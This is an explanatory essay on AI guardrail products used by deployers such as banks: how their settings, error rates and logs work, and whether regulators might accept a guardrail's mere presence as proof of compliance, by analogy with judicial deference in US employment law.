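# Could Configurable AI Guardrail Products Become Symbolic Compliance That Regulators Accept?

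## What guardrail products are and why their legal weight is in question

A guardrail product is software that screens an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions, and that customers can adjust through settings. Companies mostly use these products with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, which can otherwise insult people, make up facts or repeat somebody's personal data. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, sells Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. Microsoft builds guardrails into Foundry, its platform for AI applications, and runs them on detection models from another of its products, Azure AI Content Safety. The chipmaker NVIDIA offers NeMo Guardrails for free and describes it as an open-source package that blocks or modifies content according to policies the user defines.

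Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about accounts and savings. The bank is the deployer, the organization that puts the system to use, and it developed neither the language model nor the guardrail. Someone on its technology team switches on some filters on a settings page. Months later, a regulator asks how the bank keeps the chatbot from giving unlawful investment advice or leaking account details, and the bank truthfully answers that it has a guardrail product in place. How much that answer should count for depends on what the product does with a message, how the bank set it up, and whether anyone has checked.

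### One message through the product

Suppose a customer gives a bank's AI assistant a card number and asks whether to buy shares in a firm because a cousin has heard unannounced news about it. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the guardrail checks the message against every filter the bank has configured, running them in parallel to save time. If a filter flags the message, the customer gets a refusal the bank wrote in advance, and the system discards any response the model has begun. If no filter flags it, the model answers and the guardrail checks the answer too, then passes it on unchanged, replaces it with the refusal, or masks part of it, for example by replacing a name with {NAME}.

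Chatbots need more checkpoints when they are agents, meaning models that can use other software, called tools, to do things such as look up a balance or move money. Microsoft offers scanning for agents at four points: the user's input, the request the agent is about to send to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. The two tool checkpoints are still in preview, meaning they are not yet fully released. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five points where NeMo Guardrails has "rails": input, retrieval, dialog, execution and output. Retrieval rails filter the documents that the system fetches to base its answer on, dialog rails steer the conversation over several turns, and execution rails check tool calls and their results.

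Microsoft says each checkpoint adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds of delay, and it advises customers with heavy traffic to start with only the essential controls. AWS charges for each type of filter in use. Speed and cost therefore give deployers ordinary reasons to switch on fewer checks than the product offers.

### The settings

AWS's *Create your guardrail* describes the many filters available in Bedrock. Content filters look for hate, insults, sexual material, violence, misconduct and "prompt attacks", which are attempts to make the model ignore its instructions. Denied topics are subjects that the deployer describes for the chatbot to avoid. AWS gives the example of a banking assistant that avoids illegal investment advice. Word filters catch exact words, such as profanity or a competitor's name. Sensitive information filters block or mask personal data, but AWS calls this detection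 probabilistic, so it will sometimes miss such data. A grounding check compares an answer with the source documents and flags claims they do not support. Another check compares answers with logical rules that the deployer writes in ordinary language.

AWS requires only that a guardrail contain at least one filter and a refusal message. A bank could meet the filter requirement by blocking the name of one rival bank and nothing else.

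Defaults matter too. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* lists the default settings for the older version of the Foundry portal. The filters for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm are on at a medium level, and a detector for jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's rules) is also on. The detector for personal data and the check against source documents, probably the two features a bank would care about most, are off.

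The next setting is the strength of each filter. A filter is a classifier that scores each message, and the guardrail blocks or flags messages that score above a threshold. Amazon Bedrock's score measures how confident the classifier is that a message is harmful, while Microsoft's measures how severe the harm is. A mild insult is obviously an insult, so it may score high on Amazon's scale and low on Microsoft's. The two companies also name their settings in opposite orders of strictness, as a comparison of Microsoft's levels with AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* shows.

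| Setting | What Amazon Bedrock blocks | What Microsoft Foundry blocks or flags |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Content rated harmful with high confidence | Content of low, medium or high severity |
| Medium | Content rated harmful with high or medium confidence | Content of medium or high severity |
| High | Content rated harmful with high, medium or low confidence | Content of high severity only |

So a bank that reports "violence: High" has chosen the strictest setting in one product and the loosest ordinary setting in the other. Microsoft's own guidance is also inconsistent. In its guide to severity levels, Microsoft writes that High flags only the most severe content, but then labels it the most restrictive setting, and both can't be right. In its configuration guide, it advises customers to start restrictive by beginning with higher thresholds, which is the loosest place to begin if High flags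 only the most severe content. One customer, Kumar (2025), in *What is the right setting to allow severe content?*, complained on Microsoft's site of spending four hours with Azure support over this and of finding that the documentation and the interface disagreed. The complaint shows that a deployer can try in good faith to choose a setting and not know which one it has chosen, though a single post is not enough to estimate how many deployers have their filters the wrong way round.

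Two error rates describe how well a guardrail works at a given threshold. The miss rate is the share of harmful messages it lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless messages it blocks. A stricter threshold lowers the miss rate but raises the false alarm rate, and no available setting avoids this trade-off.

Suppose the bank's chatbot receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. A guardrail that stops 60 of the harmful messages and 99 of the harmless ones intervenes 159 times, with a miss rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Another guardrail also intervenes 159 times, but it stops 10 harmful messages and 149 harmless ones, so its miss rate is 90%.

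AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* lists the metrics a deployer can see, including the number of requests, latency, errors and the number of times a guardrail intervened. None of them counts missed harm, and none could, because the filter can't distinguish a harmful message it fails to recognize from a harmless one. To find the misses, someone has to read a sample of conversations or send test messages for which the right answer is already known.

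### Who can change the settings, and what record remains

In all three products, the deployer chooses the controls. Microsoft's Foundry can recommend a starting set based on the customer's answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent writes or runs code, and the customer can then adjust those controls.

Guardrails are easier to switch off in some products than in others. On Bedrock, a deployer can set any content filter to None. Microsoft lets every customer adjust the thresholds for the four main harm categories, but only customers it has approved can turn those filters off. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, the active rails in NeMo Guardrails are those listed in the deployer's configuration file, so anyone allowed to edit that file can remove one.

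A guardrail can also be turned on without blocking anything. In Amazon Bedrock's detect mode, the guardrail records the content it flags but takes no action. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends this mode for testing settings before they affect customers, which is a sensible use. But if a team forgets to switch out of detect mode afterward, the guardrail will keep checking every message without blocking any.

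Gaps also arise when one guardrail overrides another. A Foundry agent's guardrail completely replaces the one on the underlying model. Microsoft gives an example in which the agent's guardrail has a violence filter for input and output but not for tools. The agent's tool calls are then not scanned for violence, even if the model's guardrail includes that filter. A programmer can also specify a different guardrail in a single request, which replaces the model's guardrail for that request. The guardrail that the bank shows to its regulator may therefore not be the one that screened a particular conversation.

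The simplest way to avoid a guardrail on Bedrock is to leave it out of the request. Since March 2025, administrators have been able to write access rules that reject any request lacking the specified guardrail. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) describes this feature as "ensuring compliance with the responsible AI policies of the organization". The monitoring company Datadog sells an automated check for such rules, *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation*, which fails customers whose rules allow calls to the model without a guardrail. In April 2026, AWS began letting a central administrator impose one guardrail on every account in an organization. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* says security teams no longer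 need "to oversee and verify configurations or compliance for each account".

These are real improvements because they stop people from skipping the filter. But central enforcement guarantees only that the guardrail is present with the settings the administrator picked, and the administrator may exempt particular models. It does not guarantee a particular miss rate, which can change without any action by the bank because AWS updates the underlying detection models automatically. AWS advises customers to keep testing for that reason.

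AWS's default logs also record more about how a guardrail was set up than about how it performs. CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, captures management operations by default, including who created or changed a guardrail and when. It does not capture the guardrail's result for each message by default. *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* explains that the customer must configure and pay for those additional entries. Such an entry might show that the guardrail detected violence in an input with high confidence and blocked it. *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* says that logging the text of conversations is also disabled until the customer enables it. Cost and customers' privacy are among the decent reasons for these defaults. But a bank that keeps them can readily document that it installed a guardrail, while having no stored conversations from Bedrock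 to check for what the guardrail missed.

### Myth and ceremony

Sociologists of organizations have studied measures like the bank's guardrail for decades, mostly policies and offices. A compliance structure is a policy, office, procedure or tool that an organization sets up in response to law, such as an anti-harassment policy or a complaints hotline. A guardrail product becomes a compliance structure when a deployer installs it with legal duties in mind.

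This research starts from a 1977 article by John Meyer and Brian Rowan, *Institutionalized Organizations: Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony*. Formal structure was usually explained as a way to coordinate work. Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations also adopt a structure because the law, the professions and public opinion regard it as what a properly run organization has. By "myth" they meant a shared belief that some arrangement is the rational way to reach an end. People accept the belief without testing it in each case, though it may be true. The "ceremony" is the adoption itself, which displays good faith and earns the organization legitimacy and support. An organization that doesn't adopt the structure looks negligent.

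Structures that an organization adopts because they are well regarded may fit its daily work badly. Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations cope by decoupling, which means keeping a gap between their formal structure and what they do in practice. Mutual confidence keeps the gap open. Insiders and outsiders assume that everyone is acting in good faith, and they avoid close inspection, which might turn up something awkward. Organizations also shift their goals towards whatever is easy to show. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, it is easier to establish that a hospital treats patients than that it cures them. Similarly, it is easier to show that a guardrail screens messages than that the screening works.

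Foundry provides a modern version of the display in a workspace named "Compliance". According to Microsoft, an administrator can see there whether each model's guardrail settings match the organization's policy. A mismatch appears as "Violations detected", next to a button marked "Fix now", and the status updates within minutes of a change. The organization writes the policy itself and may enter exceptions for models that cannot meet it. "Compliance" here therefore means that a model's settings match the organization's own rules. This helps a company with hundreds of deployments find the ones it overlooked, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot gave anyone unlawful advice.

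Symbolic compliance means having compliance structures that signal attention to law, whether or not they achieve the law's purpose. A symbolic structure may work very well, and it may fail even when everyone involved was sincere. Suppose the bank serves many Polish speakers, and its compliance officer chooses Microsoft's filters after careful reading and sets them strictly. Microsoft trained and tested the text classifiers for its main harm categories on eight languages, not including Polish. It warns that accuracy in other languages may vary and asks customers to test. If the bank never does, nobody has lied and the filters may be catching most of what they should, but neither the bank nor its regulator knows whether they are.

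The sociology of symbolic compliance may fit software less well than it fits paper policies. An anti-harassment policy can go unused, whereas a guardrail in blocking mode acts on every message that passes through it, so it is less likely to be purely ceremonial. But this also makes the product more convincing as a symbol. A regulator who watches a guardrail refuse a nasty question in a demonstration has seen it work once, at one threshold, on a question that somebody chose.

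Deference means treating the presence of a compliance structure as evidence of compliance without examining whether the structure works. It can be reasonable, because checking that a guardrail is installed takes minutes, while measuring its miss rate takes expertise, access and money that a regulator may lack. The presence of a guardrail is also some evidence of compliance if deployers that have one cause less harm than those that don't. But this evidence gets weaker as its legal value rises, since careless firms then have as much reason to install the product as careful ones. American courts similarly came to accept employers' own policies and procedures as signs of fair treatment. This was part of a process that sociologists call legal endogeneity, in which law takes its meaning from the practices of the organizations it regulates.

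This leaves open whether regulators and courts could come to accept installing a guardrail product as sufficient and, if so, what would prevent that.

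## What a switched-on guardrail does and does not show

When a bank tells its regulator "we use guardrails", it could mean that it has installed a guardrail product, that it has set the product strictly, that the product catches what it should, or that customers come to less harm than they otherwise would. None of these claims guarantees the next. The bank can most easily prove that it installed the product, but the regulator cares mostly about harm to customers.

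A bank can install a guardrail without setting it strictly, since a Bedrock guardrail may consist of a single blocked word.

A strict guardrail may still catch very little, perhaps because the filter has learned almost nothing about the language or subject it is screening, or because it is misconfigured. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as monitors that score each message for danger. With replies limited to 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid score for any of 100 messages. The surrounding software treated the empty replies as a default score, so nothing signalled a fault, and changing the score at which messages are flagged would not have fixed the problem.

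A guardrail can also catch many dangerous requests without reducing harm much. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which concerns AI systems that act in a physical environment, counts separately how often a dangerous instruction gets past the guardrail and how often the dangerous result follows. The result is typically rarer, because the agent fails to carry out some of the instructions. Similarly, suppose the bank's guardrail stops 90% of requests for unlawful investment advice, but the language model would have refused nearly all of those anyway. The guardrail would then have prevented little harm. To show that harm has fallen, the bank would have to compare outcomes with and without the guardrail.

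### Two settings and a million messages

Suppose the bank's chatbot receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. Setting A catches 90% of the harmful messages and blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Setting B catches 60% and blocks 0.1%.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 900 | 600 |
| Harmful messages missed | 100 | 400 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 9,990 | 999 |
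| Interventions on the dashboard | 10,890 | 1,599 |
| Share of interventions that were correct | 8.3% | 37.5% |

The bank can tick a box marked "guardrail enabled" under either setting. The dashboard shows the number of interventions but not the number of misses, which is four times as high under Setting B.

A surge in harmful messages would barely show on the dashboard either. If harmful messages double to 2,000 out of the million while the bank uses Setting A, misses double to 200, but interventions rise only 8%, to 11,780. Someone reading the dashboard could mistake that rise for ordinary variation.

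Setting A isn't simply better. It catches 300 more harmful messages than Setting B and blocks 8,991 more harmless ones, or about 30 for each extra catch. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, writes the trade-off as a formula:

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

Here π is the share of harmful messages, FA is the false alarm rate, Miss is the miss rate, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. A lower R is better. With π at 0.001, the two settings tie when λ is about 30, so the bank should prefer Setting A if a miss is more than 30 times as bad as a false alarm. That seems plausible for leaked account details and less so for mild swearing. The bank can't get λ from a settings page, and if it picks a setting without considering λ, it still chooses a value implicitly.

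The share of correct interventions also depends heavily on who is writing to the chatbot. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) does the same calculation for defences against deception. If one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless interactions is right in 8.3% of its interventions. If one in 100 is an attack, the same defence is right in 47.6%.

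This complicates the scores that researchers publish. Many use F1, which combines the share of harmful messages caught with the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

Papers report this score on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, Setting A scores 94 and Setting B scores 75. On the bank's million messages, A scores 15 and B scores 46, even though neither setting's error rates have changed. Balanced test sets are useful because they expose both kinds of error with few items, but a deployer has to recalculate the score using its own share of harmful messages.

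Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is an even worse measure when harm is rare. On the bank's messages, Setting A is 98.99% accurate, Setting B is 99.86% accurate, and a guardrail that never blocks anything is 99.90% accurate.

Vendors advertise the accuracy of their guardrails. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025) reports that AWS extended its filters for hate, violence and other content to images. Enterprise AI World's *AWS Introduces New Policy Guardrails for Safeguarding GenAI* repeats AWS's figure of "up to 88% accuracy" in detecting harmful multimodal content, which can combine text with other media such as images. The product may be good, but a buyer can't calculate a miss rate from that figure without knowing how much of the test material was harmful and how the errors divided between misses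 and false alarms. The words "up to" also suggest that 88% is a best case.

### Misses and false alarms on the same items

Several research groups have run many guardrails on the same test items, which makes the products easier to compare. Hu drew about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful, from each of seven existing English test sets. Six general-purpose language models judged all the items. Four guard models, which developers build specifically to screen content, judged the items from six of the sets.

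All the guard models wrongly flagged fewer harmless items than the general-purpose models, which flagged 33% of them on average. But Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items, and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses were items Google never built it to catch. A deployer that installed it expecting wider protection would still be exposed to those harms.

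Among the general-purpose models, Llama 3.1 8B missed only 8% of harmful items but flagged 85% of harmless ones, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of harmful items and flagged 10% of harmless ones. An auditor who tested only with harmful items would rate Llama highly.

Some guard models balance these two kinds of error better. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 of them and finds that PolyGuard-8B missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of safe ones, a strong result by the standards of these tests. At the same rates, it would catch 904 harmful messages among the bank's million and block about 91,000 harmless ones. The real number of blocked messages should be lower, because questions about savings accounts presumably look less alarming than the safe items in a safety test, but only a test on the bank's own traffic could show how much lower.

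Some high safety scores come from blocking too much. *Omni-UBench* (2026), which tests guardrails on several types of media, therefore scores safety, utility and reliability together. The general-purpose model MiMo-V2.5 scored highest, with 91.9 out of 100. OmniGuard-7B, the best of the models trained as guardrails, scored 86.0 overall but only 67.1 on safety, so a good combined score can mislead a buyer who wants safety.

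### New test sets and other languages

Guardrails tend to do best on material that resembles their training data. Developers usually test a classifier by holding back some examples from each dataset they train it on. For classifiers that detect malicious prompts, *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares this method with holding back an entire dataset. The usual method overstated performance on unfamiliar data by 8 to 16 percentage points, and for individual datasets the gap ranged from 1 to 25 points. One cause is that a classifier can learn quirks of a particular dataset that correlate with harm only in that dataset.

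Test items sometimes end up in the training data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) presents a new guardrail that caught 99.9% of the attacks in a Russian-language test set. The paper adds that part of that set was in the model's training data, and that the figure is therefore not an independent estimate of how the guardrail would perform on new material. A vendor could truthfully quote the 99.9% in a product brochure and leave out this warning.

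The clearest evidence on languages comes from Singapore. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, built a test set called RabakBench from local web comments, rewritten versions of those comments, and messages that a language model generated. They wrote it in Singlish, an English-based creole, then translated all 1,341 messages into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They ran 13 guardrails at default settings, which is probably how many deployers use them. These are the F1 scores of five, out of 100:

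| Guardrail | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 | 21.5 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 | 47.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 | 63.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 82.3 |

Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety averaged 66.2 and Google Cloud's Model Armor 69.5. WildGuard's developers had reported an average of 86.1 on standard English test sets. WildGuard lost only about seven points in Singlish but nearly its entire score in Tamil, so a bank with Tamil-speaking customers could have learned very little about this failure from an English score.

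In Chinese, Bedrock caught roughly three in every thousand harmful messages. There are two reasons to be careful with this figure. First, the test was harsher on Bedrock than on some rivals, because about 22% of the original messages came from an automated search for items that at least one of five products, including Bedrock, misjudged. This can't explain the drop from Singlish to Chinese, though, since the Chinese messages are translations of the same items. Second, AWS has introduced a Standard tier that covers up to 60 languages (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics*, 2025). Bedrock may therefore do much better in Chinese for customers who choose that tier, but "guardrail enabled" on a bank's compliance form doesn't show whether the bank chose it.

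The high scores need checking too, because about 77% of RabakBench's messages are harmful. A filter that blocked everything would have an F1 of about 87, higher than any product's average. Qwen3Guard doesn't seem to have scored well by blocking almost everything. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it on different material in *BabelSafe*, and the 8B version wrongly flagged only 6% of basic safe queries, but it also caught just 44% of the basic unsafe ones.

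Zhao and colleagues had a language model extract safety rules from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions, then generated test queries directly in each of 13 language settings. They compared 11 existing guardrails on basic queries and on harder ones set in local, professional contexts. Qwen3Guard 8B caught 4% of the harder unsafe queries, and OpenAI's commercial moderation tool caught almost none of the unsafe queries at either level. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which received the relevant rule with each query, caught 94% of the basic unsafe queries and 72% of the harder ones. It wrongly flagged 27% of the basic safe queries and almost none of the harder safe ones. Llama Guard 3 1B flagged 46% of both the unsafe and the safe basic queries, so it did no better than chance at telling them apart.

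The team's own model, BabelGuard-7B, caught 99% and 97% of the unsafe queries. The team trained it on another portion of the same dataset, which gives it an advantage over outside products in this comparison. They caution that their test measures whether verdicts match written rules and cannot show whether an organization meets its legal obligations.

A guardrail can score responses differently across languages even when the policy is the same. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, published by Mozilla.ai, compared verdicts on English and Farsi responses in a humanitarian setting and found gaps in the scores. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents another guardrail, states that English test sets "cannot certify" performance in other languages.

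*HaloGuard 1.0* also argues that some test sets label harmless messages as harmful, so a guardrail that correctly lets them through is marked as having missed harmful ones. The argument has merit, although the guardrail's developers have an interest in making it. When Zhao and colleagues checked their own labels, human annotators agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time on average. A small difference between two products' scores on one test set is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

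Rankings also change a lot between tests. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* combines four datasets and finds that Qwen Guard 4B caught 84% of unsafe content, while larger models including gpt-oss-safeguard missed up to 75%. Yet gpt-oss-safeguard ranked second of 13 in the Singapore test, and on BabelSafe it caught far more than the 4B Qwen model, which stopped 40% of the basic unsafe queries and 4% of the harder ones. Each result can be correct for its own mix of messages, instructions and settings, so a vendor can accurately quote whichever test its product did best on.

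### Whether the filter covers the bank's own risks

A bank worries more about insider trading than about gore. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails in eight domains, including finance, law and human resources. The researchers took more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents, had language models write messages that broke a given rule, and paired these with safe messages on the same topic. Two of the researchers list an affiliation with Virtue AI, an AI security company.

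In finance, where the rules cover fraud, insider trading and money laundering, IBM's Granite Guardian 3B caught 86% of the unsafe messages and WildGuard caught 77%. Bedrock caught 53%, and Azure AI Content Safety caught none. A polite question about laundering money falls outside Microsoft's four main harm categories, so the zero reflects coverage more than quality. But a bank with no working filter for financial crime could still truthfully say that it runs Azure AI Content Safety at its strictest setting. *ExpGuard* (2026), which also introduces a guardrail, reports a similar gap. Detoxify, Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation tool scored between 0.3% and 0.6% on content from specialized domains.

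Customers can write their own rules to fill such gaps, for example as denied topics on Bedrock, but this probably works less well as the rules get more complicated. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested guard models that accept a customer's written policy and found them competitive only at the simplest level. Their performance collapsed when rules depended on one another or belonged to an unfamiliar framework. Rules in financial regulation often depend on one another because their exceptions refer to other rules.

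Guardrail products also differ in what they treat as harmful. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares what three guard models flag and finds substantial agreement between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, with a kappa of 0.60 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Llama Guard agreed less with either. Its categories derive from Meta's usage policy and give heavy weight to privacy and intellectual property. A single product's score also depends on the definition of harm. According to *FlexGuard* (2026), Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts falls by 19.2% when the test moves from a strict definition to a loose one. A miss rate is therefore meaningful only with the definition used to measure it, and the bank's definition may differ from its vendor's.

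An update to a guardrail can improve its detection of some risks while worsening its detection of others. Kang and colleagues compared four generations of Llama Guard on 23 risk categories from Instagram's rules. The average F1 score rose from 0.29 to 0.61, but the score for hate speech fell from 0.78 in the third generation to 0.73 in the fourth. If a vendor updates its detection models automatically, a deployer could get worse detection of the risk it cares about most, even if the average score improves.

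### Harms outside a filter's view

Everything so far concerns messages that somebody could, in principle, individually label harmful or harmless, but some harms don't show up in any single message.

Unequal treatment is the best-documented problem. Suppose Setting A's 1% false alarm rate is an average of 5.5% for a tenth of customers, perhaps because they write in a dialect, and 0.5% for the rest. The dashboard would look the same as if everyone faced 1%, yet the guardrail would wrongly block the first group's messages 11 times as often. Each of those errors would look like an ordinary mistake on its own.

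In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) found this kind of pattern by sending five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on words for group identity, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They blocked too much counter-speech (replies that oppose hate) and too much content related to Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, and let through too much hate speech in coded language. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others. Nobody could have seen this pattern from one decision, and an average error rate can conceal it. Hu acknowledges that *Safety-Flag* gives no breakdown by group or dialect.

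The chatbot's answers can also be unequal. If it mentions a repayment holiday only to customers who write polished English, every answer may still be courteous and accurate, leaving a content filter nothing to flag. Omissions are generally hard for these products to detect. A grounding check tests only the claims in an answer, so it misses a fee that the answer never mentions.

Harm can also build up over a conversation. An assistant might chat with a customer who has money troubles every evening for a month and encourage them each time to borrow a little more, without any single message crossing a threshold. Deployers can make this harder to notice by limiting what the guardrail checks. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that customers may want to check only the user's input and leave out the conversation history, which the product allows.

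More context seems to help. After excluding the weakest guardrails, Kang and colleagues found that 12 of the remaining 14 scored higher on conversations than on single messages in tests about code generation, and 13 of 14 did in tests about cybersecurity. But in those conversations, a user's harmful intent gradually emerges. The borrower and the bank's assistant have no harmful intent for a filter to detect, and a reviewer who read a sample of their messages one by one would probably pass them all.

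Finally, the guardrail can do harm by blocking legitimate messages. Chua and colleagues describe a Singlish phrase about jumping onto the train tracks. Local people commonly use it to express frustration, but most of the guardrails treated it as a serious sign of self-harm. At the bank, a customer reporting a fraud may use many of the same words as someone planning one. If the guardrail refuses that message, the dashboard counts the refusal as another intervention, even though the customer may have lost time in which the bank could have frozen the account.

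## How compliance structures became proof of compliance in employment law

American employers faced a problem like the bank's after Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned them from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. When accused of discrimination, they needed evidence to show the court, and often pointed to an anti-harassment policy, a grievance procedure or a formal system for evaluating staff. Over the following decades, federal judges became more willing to treat such structures as evidence that no discrimination had occurred, often without asking whether the structures worked.

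Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the best-known account of how compliance structures became proof of compliance. Meyer and Rowan had explained why organizations adopt such structures, and her theory of legal endogeneity explains how the structures can then change the law.

### From an open-ended law to a judge's inference

The process starts with an ambiguous law. Title VII bans discrimination but doesn't specify how to run a fair promotion round. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) point out in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* that no federal equal-employment statute explicitly requires employers to adopt any particular structure. A company that wants to comply, or to look as if it does, has to work out for itself what compliance involves.

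Companies mostly leave deciding how to comply with the law to professionals such as employment lawyers and personnel managers, who tend to propose things a company can set up and administer, like a grievance procedure or an equal-opportunity office. These professionals can also change what the law seems to be about. Krieger and colleagues describe how managers recast antidiscrimination policy as diversity management, which may cover variety in dress style as well as race and can treat racism as a clash of personalities.

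The structures then spread from company to company, and people start to associate them with fairness. Companies often keep these structures separate from daily practice, for example by appointing an equal-opportunity manager who has no authority to overturn a biased decision.

When an employee complains, the employer's lawyers reassure their client that its compliance structures will protect it, and they later make the same argument to judges. Some disputes never reach a judge because the employee's own lawyer also believes the structures protect the employer. Krieger and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who discourages a client from suing over harassment because the client never used the company's procedure.

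Edelman distinguishes three ways a judge can treat an employer's compliance structure. Reference means mentioning it, relevance means treating it as bearing on whether discrimination occurred, and deference means relying on it without examining it. There is nothing wrong with the first two, since a grievance procedure that employees trust and use is real evidence about an employer. But a judge has to examine the procedure to know whether employees trust it.

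The professionals who began the process then read the published opinions. A lawyer who reads that an employer won with a policy the court did not examine has good reason to recommend a similar policy to the next client, and less reason to recommend the expensive work of making it effective.

Judges can treat compliance structures as proof of compliance without being lazy or hostile to employees. Most federal judges have held leadership positions in organizations and represented large ones as lawyers, so they come to the job with much the same idea of a well-run company as managers have. Krieger and colleagues write out the reasoning as a syllogism: employers with formal structures are rational and fair and would not discriminate; this employer has formal structures; therefore this employer would not discriminate. The first premise is the weak one, and a judge can rely on it without noticing.

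*Let's Talk* (2019), an essay that applies Edelman's 2016 book *Working Law* to financial regulation, identifies three conditions that favour this process: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and the presence of legal intermediaries, meaning lawyers and others who interpret the law for firms. A speed limit meets none of them, since it is a number that a radar gun can check and that few drivers consult a lawyer about. A ban on discrimination in promotions meets all three, because the law is vague, nobody can measure a manager's motive, and a whole profession advises on compliance.

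A bank's guardrail is somewhere in between. The bank's legal duties may be vague and advisers are easy to find, but someone with the right test messages can measure the guardrail's miss rate. No test can show why a manager passed over an employee in 1985. The lack of an outcome measure for guardrails is therefore partly a choice, and it persists if nobody runs the test or the law never requires the result.

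### What counts as deference

In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the theory on 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They drew the sample from about 51,000 opinions in the legal database Westlaw, roughly two-thirds from district courts, which hold trials, and the rest from circuit courts, which hear appeals. They put the opinions in date order and took every fiftieth, moving on to the next if an opinion didn't decide the merits of a discrimination claim. Law students with at least 100 hours of training read each opinion and recorded how the judge treated 45 types of structure.

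The opinions most often mentioned ordinary personnel procedures. Evaluation procedures appeared in 29% of opinions, formal grievance procedures in 15%, and simple policies against illegal conduct in only 4%. Employers could therefore get credit for structures that were not designed to prevent discrimination.

The researchers counted a judge as deferring in any of three situations. In the simplest, the judge never considers whether the structure is adequate, as in *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984). The appeals court overturned a finding of race discrimination and pointed out that the employee had not used the hospital's grievance procedure, even though the personnel director had told him it would be "useless". The court also accepted that the hospital had let him go as part of a reduction in force, without asking why he was the only person to lose his job.

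Judges also defer when they pay lip service to adequacy, calling a structure adequate while reciting facts that plainly show otherwise. In *Lacy v. Ameritech*, the company used a rating system to decide whom to lay off. The court dismissed as irrelevant both the employee's examples of comparable white colleagues whom the company had treated better and the fact that the company had gone back and changed the system. Lip service is the most subjective category, so the researchers required two coders to agree on it independently.

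Finally, a judge may admit that a structure is defective and rely on it anyway. *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000) is an unusually clear example, though it was decided too late to be in the 1965–1999 sample. An employee told a federal court in New York that her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's anti-harassment policy required her to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the alleged harasser, and didn't promise to protect her from retaliation. She testified that she and several coworkers had been too afraid to use it. Both defects went against the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws. The court said the guidelines were not binding, dismissed the testimony about fear as "conclusory allegations", and ruled for the employer because "any reasonable policy will do".

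By contrast, the employee won in *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986). She claimed that the company had denied her a promotion because she was a woman. The company answered that its policy against nepotism ruled her out because she was married to another employee. The court read the policy and looked at how the company had used it. In many cases the company had not applied it to male applicants whose wives worked there. Nobody had mentioned the policy to her until she filed her complaint, and promoting her wouldn't have violated its precise terms.

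The Mississippi company might well have won if the court had considered only whether a policy existed. The court also asked what the policy covered, whom the company had applied it to, and when anyone first brought it up, and the answers changed the outcome. A court or regulator could ask similar questions about a bank's guardrail, such as which settings were on, which conversations it screened, and whether anyone had looked at its results before a customer complained.

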